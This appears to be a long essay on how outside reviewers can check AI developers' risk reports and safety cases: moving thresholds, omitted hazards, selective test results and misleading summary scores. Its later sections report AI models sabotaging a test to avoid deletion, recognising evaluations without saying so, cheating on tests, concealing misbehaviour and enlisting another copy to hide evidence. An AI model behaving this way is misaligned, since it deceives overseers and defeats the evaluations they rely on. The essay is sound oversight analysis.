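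A threshold that depends on competitors can move without anyone editing it. If every developer has one, a single careless release can lower the requirements for all of them, and each can truthfully report that it added little to the total risk. As a partial safeguard, Anthropic requires both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company accountable, to approve the risk report if a comparison with other companies' models plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

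### The case for changing thresholds

The limits in the first frameworks were guesses, because they covered abilities that no model yet had and attacks that nobody had tried. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for any model able to copy itself and survive on its own. Anthropic later explained that it had chosen this limit "to establish some threshold while we developed a better sense of potential threats". By October 2024 it had concluded that such abilities, at the level it first had in mind, did not require those safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that triggers more testing.

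Tests also go out of date. A test written two years ago may miss a danger that nobody had thought of then, or may flag something harmless. Anthropic gave this as its reason for replacing a fixed set of tests with a requirement to argue that each model is far enough from the threshold. If nobody could revise a framework, companies would also protect themselves by making its promises vague.

Not all the changes favour the company. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in 2024 and one for helping state weapons programmes in 2025. In April 2026 it gave the Trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve the choice of reviewer.

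Finally, both companies published their changes, so anyone can compare two versions of a safety framework and complain, as Obsolete did. Boeing's staff, by contrast, gave their reasons for describing MCAS as an old function only in an internal email.

These are good reasons to allow revisions, but they don't show that a particular revision was good. Publishing a change also doesn't give anyone outside the company the power to stop it.

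### Telling a justified revision from a convenient one

The dates are the easiest thing to check. A developer that changes a threshold before testing a new model can't be reacting to the result. If it changes the threshold after the tests but before the release, a reviewer should ask for evidence of when someone first proposed the change and what the company knew by then. The change may be innocent, since staff often notice that a rule is badly drafted only when they first apply it. In that case, they should be able to produce a draft or memo that describes the flaw without mentioning the launch.

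The reason for moving a threshold matters more than the date it moved. A good reason would still hold if the model were nowhere near the threshold. New evidence about how terrorists obtain pathogens passes this test, as does Anthropic's argument about insiders, but "We can't meet this in time" fails it. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public safety goals, Anthropic writes that it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious just because it can't achieve it. The policy has no similar rule for thresholds.

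Reviewers can also learn from the direction of repeated changes. If a threshold is an honest best guess, later evidence should justify tightening it about as often as loosening it. The probability that five changes would all loosen it is then (1/2)^5, or about 3%. This assumes that the first threshold was not deliberately strict. A developer that starts with a cautious threshold should expect to loosen it after learning more, but it can say so when it sets the threshold and state what evidence would justify loosening it.

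A reviewer should also ask what the old rule was for, and whether anything now serves that purpose. The promise to define ASL-4 early was meant to set the tests before Anthropic had a stake in the answer. A commitment to reconsider the thresholds at each upgrade doesn't do this, because the upgrade happens when a model is already at the threshold. But the six-month testing interval still ensures that tests happen regularly, as the old rule did, though less often.

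None of these signs is decisive, and a sincere reviewer inside the company will tend to find the innocent explanation convincing. So it helps to have rules that work whatever the motive was.

### Safeguards against a moving threshold

A reviewer should compare the current text with the first version as well as the last. Anthropic's policy commits the company only to recording changes from the previous version. Four revisions took effect between its risk reports of February and August 2026, so even a careful reader of the latest comparison would have missed most of the changes since the February report. A single table could show each original threshold, the current one, and every step between them with its reason. It would take a few hours to make, and reviewers could then see the full 61%.

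Developers should also give notice before they loosen a rule. Anthropic commits to publishing a new version of its policy "prior to or on its effective date", so a change can become public on the day it takes effect. A month or two of notice would give outsiders time to object while the old rule still applied. Stricter rules could start at once. Notice would sometimes delay a sensible correction, but the company could use that time to explain publicly why the old rule is mistaken.

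Someone outside the company should review any change to a threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose revisions, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Outside reviewers examine risk reports, and about once a year a third party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but that compliance check can't catch a weakened threshold. Someone reviewing the change would need to see the proposal before it took effect, along with any test results the company already had.

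The most useful safeguard is to judge the current model against both the old threshold and the new one. This usually takes little extra work, because staff can compare the same test results with both. If the model passes under both, the revision made no difference this time and nobody needs to argue about motives. If it passes only under the new threshold, the release depends on the revision, and the people who approve the release should have to defend it as they would defend an exception to the old threshold. NASA's waivers of its launch constraint were bad decisions, but each left a record that the constraint existed, whereas a review that uses a rewritten threshold has no record of the old one unless someone adds it.

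Some old rules will no longer make sense, and a reviewer can explain why. Others can't be used to test a model. For example, nobody could have scored Opus 4 against Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4. But a reviewer in May 2025 could have recorded in one sentence that Anthropic had made the promise, withdrawn it seven weeks earlier, and not fully kept it.

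## Checking for risks that are missing from the list

Comparing a model with both the old and new thresholds helps only with dangers that have a threshold. Risk reports usually list those dangers and give each a section concluding that the developer has dealt with it. A reviewer can check every section carefully and still issue a false pass if the worst danger isn't on the list.

Suppose a risk report has eight sections, each concluding that the risk is low. The reviewer spends two weeks on them and finds mistakes in two, which the developer corrects. The reviewer now feels, with some reason, that the report has stood up to hard questioning. But checking those eight sections would not have revealed a ninth risk. The developer chose the headings, so it can avoid an awkward subject by leaving it out, without writing anything false.

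### The car that would not start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how well people allow for gaps in a list. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches, and theirs covered the reasons a car might not start. As Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) explain in *Facts vs. Fears*, 93 students saw a tree with six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems", and estimated what share of failures each branch caused. Two smaller groups did the same with three of the named branches removed. The table gives the average answers of the full-tree group and one of the smaller groups.

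| Branch | Full tree | Shortened tree |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% |

The three removed branches had accounted for 39.0% of failures. If people had fully allowed for the missing branches, they would have added this to the 7.8% and put 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put 14.0% there and gave most of the rest to the branches they could still see. The other small group, whose tree lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches, put 22.7% under "all other problems" when the correct figure was 61.1%.

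In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree, with some causes left out, also thought a car was less likely to fail to start, whatever the cause. The instructions had told participants that the named categories probably didn't cover everything, so admitting in a risk report that other risks may exist is unlikely to help much.

The researchers repeated the experiment with car mechanics who had about 15 years' experience on average. Those with the shortened tree put 21.5% under "all other problems", when the correct figure was 44.1%. They moved about 41% of the missing probability to the right place, compared with about 16% for students with the same tree, so Slovic and colleagues were a little harsh in judging the mechanics almost as insensitive to the gap as the students. Only 29 mechanics took part, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew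 more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) examined three possible explanations. People may not think of the missing causes, may interpret the remaining branches broadly enough to cover them, or may trust that whoever drew the diagram included the important causes. Any of these could affect someone reading a developer's risk report. The effect may be smaller for reviewers because they have weeks to think and can look things up, which the students couldn't. But a reviewer with a conflict of interest, unlike the students, has a reason to prefer a short list.

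### A safety case with open hazards

On September 2, 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributed the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led the official review of the loss. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he published it in October 2009, and his remit included how organisations compile safety cases. The defence company BAE Systems drew up the Nimrod's safety case with the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft, and another company, QinetiQ, acted as independent adviser. In the extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave calls the safety case "a lamentable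 job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers.

Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* says that when BAE handed over the work at meetings in 2004, it gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the impression that it had completed the task properly and that they could sign it off. BAE deliberately did not tell them how many hazards it had left "Open", meaning nobody had shown that they were under control, or "Unclassified", meaning nobody had decided how serious they were. For many of these, BAE had recommended only "further work".

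This masked the risk from the people who were supposed to check for it, and the representatives were "lulled into a false sense of security". Haddon-Cave criticised three BAE managers but also held QinetiQ partly responsible. An independent adviser at those meetings could have asked how many hazards were still open, and BAE would then have had to give the number, refuse to answer, or lie.

Nimrod's safety case left some recorded hazards open and omitted other dangers. Anyone could have found the open hazards without engineering insight, because the documents recorded that work remained, but finding the omitted dangers would have been harder.

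### Does arguing for safety hide the danger?

The failure of one safety case doesn't prove that safety cases are a bad idea. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces their formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explores how developers could use them for the most advanced AI systems.

A safety case starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through an example whose main claim is that deploying a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This main claim rests on two smaller claims, that the system would not help attackers with conventional cyberattacks and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. A critic who thinks the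 main claim is wrong then has to say which smaller claim fails, and can see the developer's evidence for that claim.

Setting out the argument like this also shows how quickly doubts add up. Barrett, Fox and colleagues took a fragment with seven parts, all of which had to hold. If the parts are independent and a reviewer is 95% confident in each, the confidence in all seven together is

0.95^7 ≈ 70%.

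To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, the reviewer needs about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven parts. Several separate arguments for the same claim could lower this requirement. But the calculation covers only the parts that were written down. If a reviewer is 80% sure that the argument leaves out nothing important, their confidence in the whole argument can't exceed 80%.

Writing a safety case can also teach its authors about their own security. Sam Bowman, who helped write Anthropic's pilot risk report, says in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that his team had already written detailed safety cases for imaginary future models. But they established exactly what security they had in place only when they had to describe a real model, and this changed their priorities dramatically.

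In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases do more harm than good when AI companies write them. He thinks they would have "bad epistemic effects" because researchers would have to argue that a model is safe. The company would also want the document to look good, and would very likely carry on even if nobody could make a good case. He prefers a risk report that collects the evidence on both sides, including incidents, broken commitments, staff interviews, and places where the evidence is too thin to rule a risk out. The report wouldn't have to state how large the risk is.

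The main argument against Greenblatt's view is that developers can hide unwelcome evidence or avoid looking for it. If they have to prove safety, a lack of evidence counts against them, but if they only have to report risks, it looks like good news. The engineers at Morton Thiokol lost their argument over Challenger this way. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but he doubts that "they couldn't demonstrate safety" would ever alarm anyone enough to act. He also expects that employees working on a safety case would be less likely to search for evidence of danger. He would accept a safety case as one part of a risk report, where others could criticise it.

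Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is criticising a poor imitation of how established industries argue for safety. In those industries, they write, engineers start by identifying hazards and gather evidence about them from the first design until the system goes out of use. They base the argument for safety on this work. AI researchers have mostly kept only the last step, in which the developer tests a finished model and argues that it is safe to release because nothing bad turned up. Nobody would accept this for an aircraft engine, whose safety depends on many earlier design decisions as well as its final tests.

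They use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely rubber-stamps a decision, and say that Greenblatt's complaint echoes debates their own field has had for years. This is a good answer to the charge that safety cases must be one-sided, but a weaker answer to his prediction about what companies will do. BAE's safety case for the Nimrod was bad even though its industry knew what a proper one required, although Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* points out that the armed forces had adopted the safety case system only in 2002.

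Haddon-Cave also wanted to rename the documents "Risk Cases" and make them succinct, easy to understand and "home-grown". The British government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to UK MAA's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), a presentation by the military aviation regulator.

The disagreement depends largely on what happens when a developer can't make a convincing case. If a regulator would stop the release, requiring a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, where both sides want it. If the release would go ahead anyway, Greenblatt is probably right that the document will become advocacy. A developer can leave a danger out of a risk report as easily as out of a safety case, so neither format solves the problem of omissions by itself.

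### The outside review of DeepMind's safety case

In May 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developers did not intend. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading model, could not cause severe harm by scheming, because that would require both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation. Their tests indicated that it lacked these abilities.

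*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six people from outside DeepMind reviewed this argument, each spending about one day a week on it for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft at the end, but otherwise had little contact with them. The reviewers tried to show that the system was not safe, to counter the bias of the people who had argued that it was.

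Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down their doubts. Together, the reviewers then worked out which system and decision the safety case covered, and made their own list of ways the model could lead to severe harm. They also checked each step of the argument and its sources, and finally wrote three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments against the developer's conclusion.

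Many of the gaps they found concern what the safety case covers:

- The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on a release or had written it only as research.
- DeepMind did not define "severe harm". The reviewers had to choose their own definition, which included economic losses above $1 billion and more than 100 deaths from a single incident.
- The main claim covered any severe harm from a misaligned model, while most of the text discussed only harm through scheming.
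- The claim applied to "internal deployment", but DeepMind did not say whether this meant its own staff or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.
- It was unclear whether the claim covered harm from ordinary mistakes, or from a person misusing a model that was also scheming.

A reviewer who checked only the test results would have missed all of these. The last two also affect the size of the risk, because a model that helps a few researchers can do far less damage than one with access to the software behind Search or Android.

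The reviewers then looked for harm that needed no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, causing estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost more than $460 million. Both incidents bear on DeepMind's assumption that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, which it had supported with little more than an analogy.

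The Knight loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both events were accidents, so they don't show that a model could do the same on purpose. But the CrowdStrike failure still weakens DeepMind's assumption, because it shows that a single bad change can get past ordinary checks and cause severe harm without being skillfully hidden.

The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's tests of the two abilities, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack those abilities in real use. To its credit, DeepMind had listed some objections to its own argument, but it had neither estimated how much risk those objections left nor explained why that risk was acceptable.

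None of this shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, and the reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing an argument clear enough to criticise. They judged the safety case by the standards for a release decision, which would be too strict if it was only research. Their review came out in April 2026, almost a year after the safety case, so it couldn't have influenced the model's release.

It is also unclear how much their method contributed. They used a framework called Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield helped to create, and had no comparison group working without it. The doubts they wrote down on first reading already included many of the problems, although by then they had spent time studying the framework. The more experienced reviewers spotted more problems at that stage.

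Their recommendations mostly cover what a reviewer should obtain from the developer or work out independently. A developer should state what decision the safety case supports, describe the system and its surroundings, and say how long the conclusion remains valid. Reviewers should work out for themselves how harm could occur and which parts of the argument are weakest before they read the developer's answers to the same questions. If basic information is missing and the developer is willing to respond, reviewers can send the safety case back early instead of spending months filling the gaps themselves.

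### A procedure for finding omissions

The reviewer should list hazards before looking at the developer's list. Anyone who has just read the developer's headings will tend to think of hazards that fit under them. If there are several reviewers, each should write a list alone before the group discusses them, so that the first confident speaker doesn't determine what the others consider. Reviewers who already know the developer's framework well can bring in someone who doesn't.

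Knowing what experts have overlooked before can help reviewers spot missing risks. Slovic and colleagues collected examples from other technologies. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran too close together. Dams and levees made floods rarer, but people felt safe enough to build on the flood plain, and average yearly losses rose. A reviewer of an AI system could ask whether an attacker could disable several safeguards with one stolen password, or whether staff check the model's work less carefully now that an automatic monitor also checks it.

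A reviewer can do most of this work while the developer is still training the model. This saves time before the release and ensures that the reviewer does it before anyone knows which hazards will be inconvenient.

The next step is to compare the two lists. The overlap gives a rough idea of how much both have missed, by a method that biologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose the developer lists 30 hazards, the reviewer lists 20, and 15 appear on both. The developer has found 15 of the reviewer's 20, or three-quarters. If it found three-quarters of all hazards, the total is

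30 × 20 / 15 = 40.

The two lists contain 35 different hazards, so about five are probably missing from both. This estimate assumes that the lists are independent and that all hazards are equally easy to find. But both sides will think of the obvious hazards and may share blind spots, so the number missing is likely to be higher. The estimate is most useful as a warning against stopping once the two lists have been merged.

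If the reviewer lists a hazard that the developer didn't, the developer should either add it or explain in writing why it doesn't belong. Zvi Mowshowitz proposed something similar after noticing gaps in the first risk report under Anthropic's revised policy. He wanted a section called "Risks Not Considered" that would cover, among others, any risk in another major developer's safety plan. A sentence or two on a risk would sometimes be enough. The section would also reveal risks that a developer had dropped, as OpenAI did with persuasion in 2025.

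The comparison should include definitions, because they can exclude risks before anyone writes the list. Feakins and colleagues discuss safety cases that count only harms on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a model with a badly specified goal counts as a hazard only if it could do that much damage. A reviewer can accept a high threshold of harm for stopping a release and still want smaller failures on the list, since some may be early signs of larger ones.

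Someone on the review team should then write the strongest honest case that the system is unsafe. Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend giving this job to outsiders whose explicit goal is to find flaws. A vague warning is easy to dismiss, so the writer should describe a specific way the system could cause harm, give the evidence for each step, and identify which of the developer's claims would have to be false for that harm to occur. The developer can reply in writing. The writer will be biased toward finding danger, so another reviewer should weigh the two arguments.

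Finally, the reviewer needs a record of every hazard and doubt that the review has turned up. Engineers call this a hazard log. An AI reviewer's log might contain entries like these invented ones:

| Hazard | Severity | What would close it | Who can close it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent uses a password it finds in a colleague's files | High | Tests in five realistic offices show that it stops and asks | Outside reviewer | Open |
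| A safeguard and its backup depend on the same login server | Unclassified | Engineers show that both still work when the server is down | Security reviewer | Open |
| An agent deletes files that staff can restore from a backup | Low | A named manager accepts the remaining risk | Chief safety officer | Closed |

An entry should never be closed with "further work needed". It should name the work, who will do it and when, and stay open until someone else has checked the result. If the developer decides to live with a hazard, the log should record who accepted it and why, so that a later reader can tell an accepted risk from a forgotten one. At the end of their project, the DeepMind reviewers went back to their first list of doubts and found a few significant ones they had never followed up, despite weeks of structured work.

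A review should give the number of open and unclassified hazards on its first page, next to the conclusion. This count is crude, since one open hazard can matter more than 20 others, and a developer could reduce it by merging entries. But if the Nimrod's safety case had presented the count this way, QinetiQ and the ministry's team would have had to look at it before they accepted the safety case as finished.

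## Reading test results that were selected or worded to reassure

A reviewer with a complete list of hazards still has to judge the evidence on each one, and most of that evidence comes from tests that the developer chose, ran and described. A risk report can mislead even if every figure in it is correct. The developer may have run several tests and reported only the one that went best, or tested too weakly to reveal a dangerous ability. Staff may write that a model lacks an ability when they merely haven't seen it, or sum up mixed results with whichever number looks best. A sincere employee can do any of these things, because each has some innocent justification.

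### The best of five tests

A test can be modeled as a noisy measurement of how dangerous a system is, with errors that follow a bell curve. If the system's true level is one standard deviation above the danger threshold, a single test will still read below the threshold, giving a false pass, about 16% of the time.

If the developer runs five independent tests and reports only the best result, the system passes unless all five catch it. The probability of a false pass is then

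1 − 0.84^5 ≈ 58%.

The developer would reach the same 58% by running a test up to five times and stopping once the system passed. Staff can easily do this in good faith, because they tend to look for faults in a test only after an alarming result.

Selection also makes a pass less informative. A safe system one standard deviation below the threshold passes a single test 84% of the time, about five times as often as the dangerous system. If the developer reports the best of five results, the safe system passes almost every time, but less than twice as often as the dangerous one. If the developer averaged all five results instead, the dangerous system would pass only about 1% of the time. Real tests often share flaws and produce similar errors, which would reduce both the harm from picking the best result and the benefit from averaging.

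### Who paid for the drug trial

Medicine offers a way to measure how a sponsor's interest affects published results, because drug companies fund many trials of their own products and other people often test the same products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers on the subject. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies favoured a treatment, about 64% of sponsored studies would report favourable results and 67% would draw favourable conclusions. The reviewers rated the evidence for the first ratio as moderate quality and the evidence for the second as low quality.

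The usual signs of a badly run trial didn't explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others in assigning patients to groups and following them up, and better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who is getting which treatment). A reviewer with a standard checklist would have found little wrong with them. But their conclusions agreed less often with their results, so some of the bias probably entered in the write-up.

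Sismondo (2021) writes in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* that drug companies have many opportunities to influence a trial, because they and their contractors design, run, analyse and write up most of the trials they sponsor. They can choose a convenient dose, competing drug or trial length, and decide which results to publish. Sismondo concludes from the Cochrane figures that industry funding biases results, since nothing suggests that other funding pushes them in a consistent direction.

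The figures don't quite prove this, because companies might pay for trials of better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this problem by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs against the same competitors. A drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

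Selective publication explained most of the effect. Sponsored trials were more likely to be published when the sponsor's drug did well, and the effect shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. Sponsored trials resembled the others in length, dose and patients, though she could check only the characteristics that researchers had recorded. Most of the bias therefore came from selecting among honest measurements, much as the 58% above did.

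### Testing too weakly

A model's performance in a test depends on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out its abilities. They can give the model better instructions, tools, more attempts or extra training. A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the testers stopped early.

A model's test score can be far below what it can achieve with better tools. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. Another team then gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several.

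Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests set a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound, because a model that fails a task in testing may still be able to do it. They accept that tests could in principle rule out misuse if the testers were better than any attacker at finding dangerous abilities, for instance because they had a version of the model without safety training. But they think it extremely likely that the tests of 2024 would miss important abilities or ways of attacking.

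The claim that failing to elicit an ability is never strong evidence of its absence seems too sweeping. If specialists who usually succeed when an ability is present try for six months and fail, that is good evidence that the ability is absent. But testing this thoroughly takes time and money, and a developer that hopes for a low score saves both by stopping early, much as the auditors in Gujarat saved money by not taking readings.

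A reviewer therefore needs to know how the developer tested as well as what it found. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI studies, proposes that researchers report which version of a model they tested and how they elicited its abilities. A risk report should include the same details, along with how many hours the testers spent and what they would have tried next.

### From "not observed" to "absent"

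If staff read 300 test transcripts and find no sabotage, they can rule out only sabotage rates above about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A model that sabotaged one task in 100 would produce 300 clean transcripts about 5% of the time (0.99^300). Staff who write that the model does not sabotage its work are therefore overstating the result. If customers gave the model a million tasks, a rate just below 1% would mean almost 10,000 acts of sabotage.

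Even this assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in real use. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* collects evidence that it may not. In one experiment, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test and planted a note warning that a high score would lead to a model's deletion. o3 worked out the correct answers, then submitted answers that earned a failing score. The UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

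A model that recognises a test can make a clean result nearly worthless, as a made-up example shows. Say a dangerous model misbehaves in 90% of the tests that it takes for real work. If it never recognises a test, it passes only 10% of the time. If it recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in all of those, it passes

80% + 20% × 10% = 82%

of the time. If a safe model always passes, a pass is ten times as likely from the safe model in the first case, but only 1.2 times as likely in the second. A failure remains just as alarming. Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does, so the 80% figure for Opus 4.6 doesn't show that its good results were false. It does mean that a reviewer needs some other reason to trust them.

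Barnett and Thiergart apply this to "honeypots", tests that offer a model an apparent chance to do harm unnoticed. A model that takes the chance reveals a problem, but they argue that if it doesn't, the testers still have no robust evidence that its aims are safe, because it may have recognised the trap. A clean result can therefore support a claim about what the model did in the test, but not a general claim about its aims.

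METR considered the same difficulty in June 2026, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated on tests and concealed misbehaviour, but did so fairly openly. METR found this reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR might worry more if later models seemed to misbehave much less, because those models could have learned to evade monitoring.

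METR's reasoning is coherent, but open cheating shows only that OpenAI can catch what a model doesn't hide well. METR also reported that the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. If METR can find visible misconduct reassuring, readers may fairly ask what would have alarmed it. METR added that ordinary pre-release testing cannot show whether models are learning to avoid detection, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's systems.

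### One set of results, three numbers

METR's main measurement of Sol was its 50% time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The result depended on how METR treated cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
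| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Each way of scoring the cheating attempts has a reasonable defence. METR's standard practice is to count them as failures, which limits the measure to tasks the model did properly. But this can understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats might also have been able to do the task honestly. Leaving the attempts out avoids guessing, but it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, although finding a way to cheat also takes skill.

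A developer could truthfully have reported 11.3 hours to make its model seem manageable, or over 270 to impress customers. METR published all three figures and said none was a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgement on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, and OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's post before publication. Outsiders can therefore assess the warning about the three figures more easily than the reassuring conclusion.

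A summary number can also be badly designed from the start. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a test in which a model labels records of what AI agents did as safe or unsafe. Its main score, called F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores

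2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) ≈ 0.69.

This beats five of the 21 real models they scored, even though the program never reads a record. The program would score 0.5, no better than guessing, on a measure that gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records.

Developers can also choose among tests. Wang and colleagues gave 18 models three agent-safety tests. The small model Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, but last at recognising harmless records in R-Judge. The tests measure different things, so neither result is wrong. But AgentHarm's score doesn't distinguish a model that refuses a harmful task from one that tries and fails, so a model may look safer because it is less capable.

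### Safety scores that rise with ability

Developers can also present a more capable model as a safer one. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, named this practice in the AI context and tried to measure how many safety tests allowed it. They gave each of 26 chat models one ability score, a weighted combination of its results on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They chose the weights that captured the most variation between models, about 71%. Then they checked whether models with higher ability scores also ranked higher on safety tests.

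Scores on about half of the safety tests closely tracked models' ability. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation was 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether they recognise moral considerations. Mathematics scores on two American college entrance exams correlate with each other about as strongly. Several tests of bias and of resistance to jailbreaks had low or negative correlations with ability. More capable models did worse on sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer (−0.67), and knew more that could help someone make weapons.

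A test whose scores rise with a model's ability may still measure something worthwhile. For example, a model that repeats fewer medical myths does less harm in that respect. But if any larger model would have scored higher, the developer can't present the improvement as the result of its safety work. Nor can the developer infer that total risk has fallen, since the same model may be more useful to someone planning an attack.

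Those models are now old, and later work has complicated the finding. Wang and colleagues found that even within one test, the correlation with ability depends on which summary score is used. R-Judge scores that weighted safe and unsafe records equally had a correlation of 0.71 with a general knowledge test, but the share of safe records that models labelled correctly had a correlation of only 0.16. Results from only a few models can also easily mislead. In the same study, two safety tests appeared to trade off strongly among seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but not among 18 (0.02).

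*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports preliminary signs from several agent tests that more capable models may sometimes be easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. It also notes that few tests weight failures by severity, so an average score can hide one disastrous failure among many trivial ones.

Ren and colleagues recommended that anyone who publishes a safety test also report how strongly its scores correlate with model capability. A reviewer can use this figure to ask how much a safety score would have improved if the developer had trained a more capable model and done no new safety work.

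### What to ask for

Registering tests in advance is the best-supported safeguard, though the evidence comes from drug trials. Before testing starts, the developer would file a dated plan with someone outside the company, listing the tests, the model version, the number of runs, how cheating would be handled, the summary number and the pass mark. In 2005, leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance. Oostrom found that sponsorship affected reported results less after this change, and less in registered trials than in unregistered ones. Other rules and attitudes changed in the same years, so registration may not explain the whole drop. Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, report that the number of results from unregistered trials jumps just past the threshold for statistical significance.

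Somebody also has to compare the plan with the report. The James Lind Library, which documents the history of medical testing, describes a comparison of this kind for 274 Danish trials. The reported outcomes differed systematically from the planned ones, although the trial investigators denied suppressing anything. Publishing a plan may do little by itself. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 90% of sponsored trials with a public protocol favoured the sponsor, compared with 84% of those without one. These trials were unusually prominent, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

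AI testers sometimes have good reasons to depart from a plan. METR had a standard rule for handling cheating before it tested Sol, but applying the rule produced a figure that METR didn't trust. In such a case, the developer can report the planned result beside the new one and explain the change.

The reviewer should ask for the results of every run, including any that staff stopped or discarded, and why they did so. Computer logs are a better source than a list the testers compiled. If staff discarded eight alarming runs for technical faults but no reassuring ones, they probably looked for faults only when they disliked the result. The reviewer could then check the reassuring runs for the same faults.

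For each test, the developer should also state in advance what result would count as a failure. If nobody can name one, the test can't affect the decision. The test is also weak if a dangerous model would rarely produce the named result. Testers could check this by running the test on a model they had deliberately trained to misbehave. If they caught it only half the time, a clean result for the real model would be weak evidence of safety. Catching it reliably would not prove that the test works, because a planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one.

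Sponsored drug studies sometimes drew conclusions that their results didn't support, so reviewers should write their own conclusion from the data before reading the developer's. They can then ask what each reassuring sentence leaves out. The examples below are invented.

| Sentence in a risk report | What the reviewer still needs to know |
|---|---|
| "We observed no sabotage." | How many runs did staff examine, and could the model recognise them as tests? |
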